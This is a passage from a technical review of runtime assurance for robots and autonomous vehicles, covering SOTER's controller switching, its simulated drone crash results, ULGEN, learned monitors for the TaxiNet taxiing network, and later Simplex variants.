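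The advanced controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time in the much longer simulation described below, but they must have been in charge for far less of the timed route. If each controller kept to its usual pace on that route, the safe controller flew about 29% of the distance and used roughly half of the 14 seconds. The advanced controller's share of the time therefore depends heavily on how close the route passes to obstacles, and the 96% figure comes from one simulated city.

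Protection also slows ground robots. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, it kept a wheeled robot within 0.9 m of its path but lowered its average speed. Once the safe controller took over, it had to stay in control for at least 12.45 seconds, which delayed the return to the faster controller.

### 34 crashes in 104 hours

For the stress test, the team ran the protected software in the Gazebo simulator with PX4's real firmware in the loop. The drone flew between randomly generated points for 104 hours and covered about 1,500 km. Desai and colleagues counted 109 disengagements, which they define as cases where a safe controller took over and avoided a potential failure. They also counted 34 crashes, about one every three hours.

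According to Desai and colleagues, the decision module switched in all 34 cases, but the operating system did not run the safe controller in time. Safety depended on the switches, and 24% of them ended in a crash if the crashes are separate from the 109 disengagements, or 31% if they are included.

These results are consistent with the proof because the tested software did not meet the proof's assumption about timing. Desai and colleagues believe that a real-time operating system would prevent the crashes. That is plausible, since such a system can reserve processor time for the safe controller, but they did not repeat the test on one. They also don't report how late the safe controller was. The delays might be shorter on a real drone if the simulator was competing with the drone's software for the same processor, or they might be longer because the drone's computer is smaller.

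A longer look-ahead would also help. In the earlier example of a robot approaching a wall at 2 m/s, with Δ = 0.1 s, a look-ahead of 3Δ moves the switching point from 1.88 m to 2.38 m. The extra half metre lets the safe controller start one period late without a collision. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* uses a similar margin for a car following another car. In the lowest of its four risk levels, the car can misjudge its risk at two consecutive checks before it breaks the minimum distance. Such a margin covers only a fixed number of missed deadlines, so the engineer still needs a limit on the delay.

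Desai and colleagues report no matching run without SOTER, so the number of crashes it prevented in this test is unknown. Some of the 109 disengagements probably did prevent crashes, since PX4's controller had flown into obstacles in the team's earlier trial. Others may have been unnecessary, because the look-ahead allows for every possible command.

A better test would send the drone to the same sequence of points under the advanced controller alone, the safe controller alone and SOTER. *RTAEval* (2023) presents a tool for such comparisons, which lets a researcher define a scenario once and then plug in different decision modules and metrics. To check the explanation for the crashes, the team would also have needed a run with guaranteed deadlines and everything else unchanged.

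### Flights on the real drone

Desai and colleagues also flew a 3DR Iris, a small quadcopter with the PX4 autopilot. They refer readers to videos of these flights but don't report the number of flights, switches or crashes. The crash and disengagement figures all come from simulation.

On the project website, Desai and colleagues identify the city surveillance videos as Gazebo simulations. Other videos show smaller demonstrations in a workspace with numbered white cards. In one, the team set the battery to run out after three surveillance points, and the drone always returned to its charging point before visiting a fourth. In another, the advanced controller is an exploration planner that does not know where a wall is. When the drone gets too close to it, the safe controller takes the drone back to the middle of the workspace, and exploration resumes.

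These demonstrations show that the switching can work outside the simulator. They give little evidence of how often it fails, because a video of a few minutes would usually show no crash even if the real drone crashed as often as the simulated one.

### SOTER on ROS: two robots and three monitors

In the 2020 version by Shivakumar and colleagues, the motion planner and the plan executor, which carries out the planner's route, are both runtime assurance modules.

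Its first case study closely resembles the exploration video. A simulated drone explores a 5 by 5 grid with a wall on each side, using a planner that does not account for the walls. The decision module measures its look-ahead in waypoints, and the plan executor queries it once for each step of the route. The time between checks therefore depends on how long each step takes. The original proof requires a check every Δ seconds, so it does not apply here.

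In the second case study, two TurtleBot3 ground robots drive to random destinations among static obstacles. Each robot has its own planner and plan executor, and its decision module combines three monitors:

- The collision monitor compares the next waypoints of both robots. If they are about to meet, one waits until the other has reached its destination.
- The geofence monitor checks whether the route leaves the grid. If it does, the robot abandons the rest of the route and skips to its next destination.
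- The battery monitor checks whether the robot has enough charge for its next few waypoints. If not, the safe controller drives it to its charging station.

More than one monitor can raise an alarm at once, and each has a different safe controller. Shivakumar and colleagues ranked the monitors by hand, with collision avoidance first, then the geofence, then the battery. They describe combining the monitors' decisions as "still a manual step". They include a video of the combined monitors with their code, but neither the paper nor the code page gives the number of runs or a failure rate.

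Theorem 4.1 does not cover this design because all three safe controllers direct the same robot through the same plan executor, which violates the theorem's condition on outputs. The ranking determines which command the robot obeys, but it undermines the lower-ranked guarantees. For example, the battery guarantee depends on the robot heading for its charger once the battery monitor raises an alarm. If the collision monitor then commands the robot to wait, the battery continues to drain and the guarantee no longer applies.

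Another weakness of the battery monitor, as Shivakumar and colleagues describe it, is that it checks the charge needed for the next waypoints but not for the drive to the charging station afterwards. The original drone's rule accounted for the equivalent energy use with T_max. A ground robot with a flat battery usually stops, so the omission and the low ranking may both be tolerable here, but on a drone either could cause a crash.

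To restore the guarantee, engineers could prove that each higher-ranked safe controller also respects the rules ranked below it, or design one safe controller that satisfies all the rules together. They could also connect the modules in a chain, as on the surveillance drone, but would then have to prove that each module does what the next one relies on. Desai and colleagues left a related problem for future work in the original paper. When one module switches to its safe controller, another may have to switch too, because the first relies on a guarantee that only the second's safe controller provides.

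*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* ranks a car's backup controllers and proves guarantees for the combined system. It places one Simplex system inside another, giving the car two backup controllers. One tries to reach the car's goal safely, and the other only avoids collisions. Each takes over while the conditions it needs still hold. The paper proves that the car stays safe and reaches its goal under one set of assumptions about its surroundings, and meets a separate safety guarantee under another. The SOTER on ROS ranking has no equivalent conditions for switching from one safe controller to another.

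Jäger and colleagues also give one decision module several safe controllers, which it can switch between to speed up recovery. They analyse in advance the region from which each controller can recover. Their problem is easier in one respect, because all their controllers enforce the same rule, to keep the robot near its path, whereas the delivery robots' controllers enforce rules that can conflict.

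### ULGEN

*ULGEN* (Yalcinkaya, Torfah and colleagues, 2023) presents a successor to SOTER that allows several advanced and several safe controllers in one module. Each controller is meant for particular operating conditions, and the decision module chooses among them. A robot could have, for instance, one advanced controller for daylight and another for darkness, with separate safe controllers for landing and for returning to base. The team includes Desai and Seshia from the original SOTER project.

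A programmer can also set each module to run either at fixed intervals, as in the original SOTER, or in response to events, as in the 2020 version. This suits a drone, whose flight controller has to run at a steady rate while its mission software waits for events such as a new delivery.

Messages between ULGEN's processes can have priorities, which Yalcinkaya and colleagues consider necessary for contingency plans and interrupts. In an ordinary queue, a low-battery warning might have to wait behind several new destinations, but a higher priority lets it go first. If the warning calls for a return to base and a collision alarm calls for a stop, the rules for combining controllers, not the message priorities, determine what the robot should do. ULGEN's own definition of a well-formed module requires the combination to preserve the safety rules that the individual safe controllers guarantee.

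Yalcinkaya and colleagues compared ULGEN's safety guarantees with those of other runtime assurance frameworks and tested it in five case studies, in simulation and on a real robot. The choice of operating conditions matters more in ULGEN than in SOTER, because ULGEN's decision module has to account for which conditions suit each controller.

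## When to switch if the safe conditions are not known in advance

SOTER's decision module requires an accurate position for the robot and a model of how it could move within 2Δ. If the controller steers by camera, the position estimate can be wrong. Suppose a neural network estimates how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a runway, and a shadow makes it output 0.5 m when the true distance is 4 m. A decision module that uses the same estimate will compute the reachable set around the wrong position and find no danger.

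A second, trustworthy source of position would solve this, but the aircraft may not have one. Engineers also can't extend the reachable set to cover the network's errors, because they have equations for how wheels and brakes move an aircraft but not for how the angle of the sun or a patch of rubber on the tarmac changes the network's output.

They can, however, find out under which conditions the network keeps the aircraft safe, and switch to another controller everywhere else. These conditions form the network's operational design domain. Cluitmans (2025), in *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, restates the Berkeley group's formal definition. It has three parts: the things a monitor can observe during operation, a mapping obs from complete runs of the system to those observations, and a prediction horizon of d steps. Put slightly more explicitly,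 a sequence of observations σ belongs to the domain if

for every run τ with obs(τ) = σ, and every τ′ by which the system can continue for d steps, τ·τ′ satisfies φ

where φ is the safety rule. A monitor reads a fixed number of recent observations and predicts whether the system will stay within the domain. The definition is as strict as SOTER's look-ahead, since it covers every possible continuation. But nobody can compute this set for a black-box network, so engineers learn an approximation from simulations.

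### The TaxiNet study

In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (2021), Torfah, Junges and colleagues learned such a monitor for TaxiNet, Boeing's experimental neural network for taxiing. TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using images from a camera on the right wing, and a controller uses the estimate to steer. The team, which included Seshia, knew nothing about the images Boeing had used to train the network.

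The safety rule required the aircraft to get within 2.5 m of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the simulation. The team generated test conditions with Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes. The time of day ranged from 6 am to 6 pm, it rained in a third of the scenes, and the aircraft started up to 8 m from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. VerifAI, the group's open-source testing toolkit, ran the scenes in the X-Plane flight simulator and checked whether the aircraft met the rule.

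The team then labelled every time step in 500 simulations as safe or unsafe. To label step 100, for example, they skipped the next five steps and looked at steps 106 to 115. If the rule held in at least eight of those ten, step 100 counted as safe. The five-step gap is the prediction horizon, which engineers usually base on the time a contingency plan needs, so it serves much the same purpose as SOTER's 2Δ. Under the eight-out-of-ten test, a step can count as safe despite brief violations, which SOTER's proof does not allow.

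An algorithm used these labels to learn a decision tree, a series of simple questions about the observations that determines whether to raise an alarm. The team weighted the learning to favour false alarms over missed dangers. They also advised against giving a monitor the camera images or TaxiNet's own output, since the reliability of both was in doubt.

The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the aircraft's starting position and heading. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, when TaxiNet steered the aircraft off the runway in most simulations. The aircraft's own shadow caused these errors. On very cloudy afternoons, when there was no shadow, the monitor raised far fewer alarms. An earlier manual analysis had found the same fault, and retraining TaxiNet on afternoon images had removed it.

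Even with this monitor, the aircraft often left the runway near the markers at 1,000 feet, where long black skid marks covered the white centreline. The team therefore built a second monitor that also used information about skid marks from the last ten time steps. After ten steps on a marked stretch, this monitor switched to the safe controller, which steered the aircraft back to the centre. TaxiNet resumed control once the skid marks ended.

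The formal definition helps explain why the first monitor failed. On a clear morning, the monitor received the same observations whether the runway was clean or covered in rubber. Neither case belonged to the operational design domain, because one of the two runs could end in a violation. More simulations would not have helped the monitor tell them apart, so someone had to notice the pattern and add the missing feature.

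Each added feature increases the number of cases to learn. Torfah and colleagues calculate that even a coarse division of time, cloud, rain, starting position and skid marks gives 6,144 combinations. If the skid marks can change at each step of a ten-step sequence while the other features stay fixed, there are about 3.1 million possible sequences.

The safe controller was a simple program that mimicked human control. Using it showed that the switching could work, but a real pilot would have to notice the alarm, understand the situation and take over in time. The study therefore did not meet VeHICaL's aim of a verified handover to a person. It also defined no equivalent of SOTER's safer set, so nothing guarantees that the aircraft is well placed when TaxiNet regains control.

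### A statistical claim instead of a proof

SOTER's theorem covers every run that meets its conditions, but a learned monitor is usually guaranteed only to be "probably approximately correct", meaning that with enough training data, it is very likely to be right about most of the sequences it encounters. If a finished monitor missed no dangers in 500 new simulations, engineers could be 95% confident that it misses a danger in fewer than about 0.6% of runs. At an airport with 1,000 taxi runs a day, that would still allow up to six misses a day.

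Even this figure applies only if real conditions occur about as often as they do in the simulator. Adaptive conformal prediction relaxes that assumption by adjusting its error margins as new data arrives. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) combines it with further learning during operation to keep a probabilistic guarantee when conditions differ from those in training. Such guarantees generally concern the average error over a long period, so several errors can still occur in a row just after conditions change.

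Torfah and colleagues accept that their monitors can miss dangers and raise false alarms. They argue that a monitor that never missed a danger would usually raise so many alarms that people would ignore it. This is reasonable for a human operator, but less so for an automatic switch, which would respond to every alarm. Their evidence for TaxiNet is a set of example runs, and they don't report rates of missed dangers or false alarms.

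*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that when a monitor relies on quantities such as confidence or timing margins, a formal specification alone cannot determine the right threshold for intervention, so engineers have to calibrate it through testing. In SOTER, by contrast, the switching point follows from the safe set, the motion model and Δ.

### Later monitors from the Berkeley group

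In 2022, the Berkeley researchers extended the TaxiNet study's one-time learning into a loop, which they tried on an autonomous driving task. They learned a monitor, tested its predictions against the system's behaviour in simulation, and used the errors to refine it. The loop can correct mistakes about conditions that the monitor can observe, but it would not have helped the first TaxiNet monitor account for skid marks, which that monitor could not observe.

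Cluitmans applied a variant of this method to three simulated scenarios in which a moving car had to avoid a parked one. In simple scenarios, the decision trees kept collisions rare without raising too many alarms. In more complex ones, they fitted the training data too closely and raised far more alarms than there were violations. Cluitmans also counted late alarms, because a correct prediction doesn't help if the car can no longer stop.

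Because any single learned monitor may turn out badly by chance, the Berkeley group and its partners combined several in 2023, using majority votes among other methods. They proved a bound on the risk of misclassification that falls exponentially with the number of monitors, and a driving case study showed a benefit. For example, if three monitors each err 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. But monitors that all lack the same feature will not err independently, so three copies of the first TaxiNet monitor would probably all have missed the skid marks.

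*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, including Seshia and Torfah, 2026) uses a monitor to choose among several neural controllers. Like ULGEN, the design assumes that different controllers suit different conditions. If the monitor accepts none of them, it switches to a slow fail-safe controller. The design needs no motion model, so unlike SOTER, it does not assume that someone can compute a reachable set.

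For each controller c, the monitor estimates the probability of a violation in context ξ as

σ(θ_c · ξ)

where ξ lists features such as the weather and the distance to the next car, θ_c contains learned weights, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm repeatedly simulates the combination of controller and context about which it is least certain. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which is how much likelier a violation is with the monitor's choice than with the best available choice, in the worst context. After T rounds, the bound is proportional to log(T)/√T, so raising T from 1,000 to 4,000 shrinks it by about 40%.

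A monitor can have low regret and still be unsafe. If every neural controller fails 40% of the time in fog, a monitor that picks the best of them has no regret but still fails 40% of the time. Safety then depends on the fail-safe and on the threshold for using it.

The team tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator with 15 controllers, each trained for different conditions, and evaluated each method over 500 simulations. The car was not allowed to leave its lane for more than 30 simulation steps. In a second scenario, with pedestrians and other traffic, it also had to avoid crashes. When the controllers' outputs were averaged, the car broke these rules in more than half of the runs in the first scenario and almost 90% in the second. Without the fail-safe, the monitor improved the success rate by around 30%. With the fail-safe, and a tolerance of up to 30% for unnecessary switches,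 the success rate reached at most 80% in the first scenario and 70% in the second. These rates are clearly better than with averaging, but still far below what a safety case would need.

### Learning the error in the motion model

Claire Tomlin's group at Berkeley had earlier used learning to improve the motion model instead of doing without one. Akametalu and colleagues (2014) start with an approximate model and treat its errors as an unknown disturbance. They estimate the size of that disturbance from flight data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that also gives the uncertainty of its estimates. A reachability analysis then finds the states in which a safe controller can withstand any disturbance within the estimated limits. The learning controller can take any action inside this set, and the safe controller takes over at the edge. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based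 Control*, Fisac and colleagues develop this approach further and add a check during operation that makes the system more cautious if its measured motion no longer fits the learned limits.

In the earlier example of a robot and a wall, such learning can reduce the distance the robot must allow for stopping. If the robot should brake at 2 m/s² but engineers allow for an error of 0.5 m/s², it must allow 1.33 m to stop from 2 m/s. If data reduce the possible error to 0.1 m/s², it must allow only 1.05 m. On a wet floor, the robot could measure its weaker braking and keep a greater distance, provided it detected the change before it needed to stop. SOTER cannot make this adjustment because its model is fixed. With learned limits, the guarantee is again probabilistic, because the limits hold only with a certain confidence.

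This approach would not have solved TaxiNet's problem, because it corrects errors in how the vehicle moves but still depends on knowing where the vehicle is.

### Other premises under test

*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) relaxes SOTER's assumption that the state estimate can be trusted. Its monitor uses a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between states probabilistically and an observer sees only imperfect signs of the current state. The team learns the model's probabilities from simulations as ranges instead of single numbers. The monitor calculates the highest risk of a violation consistent with these ranges and its observations, and raises an alarm if that risk exceeds a threshold.

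If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than that of an ideal monitor with the same observations. The ranges converge on the true values as the number of samples grows, but only if the model contains the right states. In a test where one robot observed another's position, an ordinary model with single probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half of the cases, while the version with ranges almost never did.

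In a toy benchmark based on snakes and ladders, even the cautious monitor underestimated some risks when some state variables were hidden from the learner. The method also scaled poorly. On a landing scenario with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, and a scenario twice as large did not finish within 12 hours.

In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Lui Sha, who pioneered the Simplex architecture, challenge the premise that the safety side of the system may use only verified components. They start with a self-driving car that brakes whenever its verified LiDAR (laser-ranging) detector finds an obstacle that the neural network missed, even one in the next lane. They then let the safety layer also use the network's lane detection, so that it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the throttle for those in adjacent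 lanes, and ignores the rest.

Their theorem allows this if lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, meaning that neither depends on the other's output. If only the obstacle detector fails, the original guarantee still holds. If both fail, the probability of an unsafe outcome is

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

where f₁ and f₂ are the probabilities that a lane fault and an obstacle fault, respectively, affect the car's planning, and f₃ is the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. With invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the risk is 36%, compared with 20% if the safety layer ignores lane data and 60% with no safety layer.

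Both functions can still fail at once even if they are independent in this sense, because they may use the same sensors and one shadow or rainstorm could mislead both. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee does not cover such double faults. Their CARLA tests used static obstacles, clear daylight and good roads, and assumed correct lane detection. The tests can therefore show whether the design avoids unnecessary braking, but not how it would perform in the conditions where TaxiNet failed.

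SOTER assumes that every node runs on time. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) address this assumption in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* by dividing one computer into two isolated parts. The first runs the neural controller on Linux, and the second runs the safe controller and monitor. In their first experiment, with a motor-driven inverted pendulum, the second part used a real-time operating system. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked the pendulum's state and whether Linux had delivered a fresh command. A late command could therefore trigger a switch without delaying the safe controller.

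The monitor calculates an instability index, xᵀPx, where x contains the pendulum's angles and speeds and P is a matrix that defines a region from which the safe controller can recover. It switches to the safe controller when the index reaches 1 and switches back only below 0.1, which prevents rapid alternation. When the team gave the pendulum a strong push, the safe controller took over, rebalanced it and returned control. Over 10,000 samples, the complete loop through the neural network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, so the slowest case barely met the 4-millisecond deadline.

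Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a stability guarantee would require the monitor to predict the state one step ahead. They left this prediction out because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was conservative, and they saw no failures from omitting it. SOTER does look ahead, but its simulations lacked the dependable timing that the pendulum had.

The team's second experiment used a wheeled rover in a corridor. They could not easily write equations for every unsafe situation, so the monitor used LiDAR to measure safety zones around the rover. The camera fed only the neural controller, so the monitor had the second source of information that TaxiNet lacked. This approach suits a corridor, where the danger is a solid wall, but distance readings alone would not be enough for an aircraft to locate a painted centreline.
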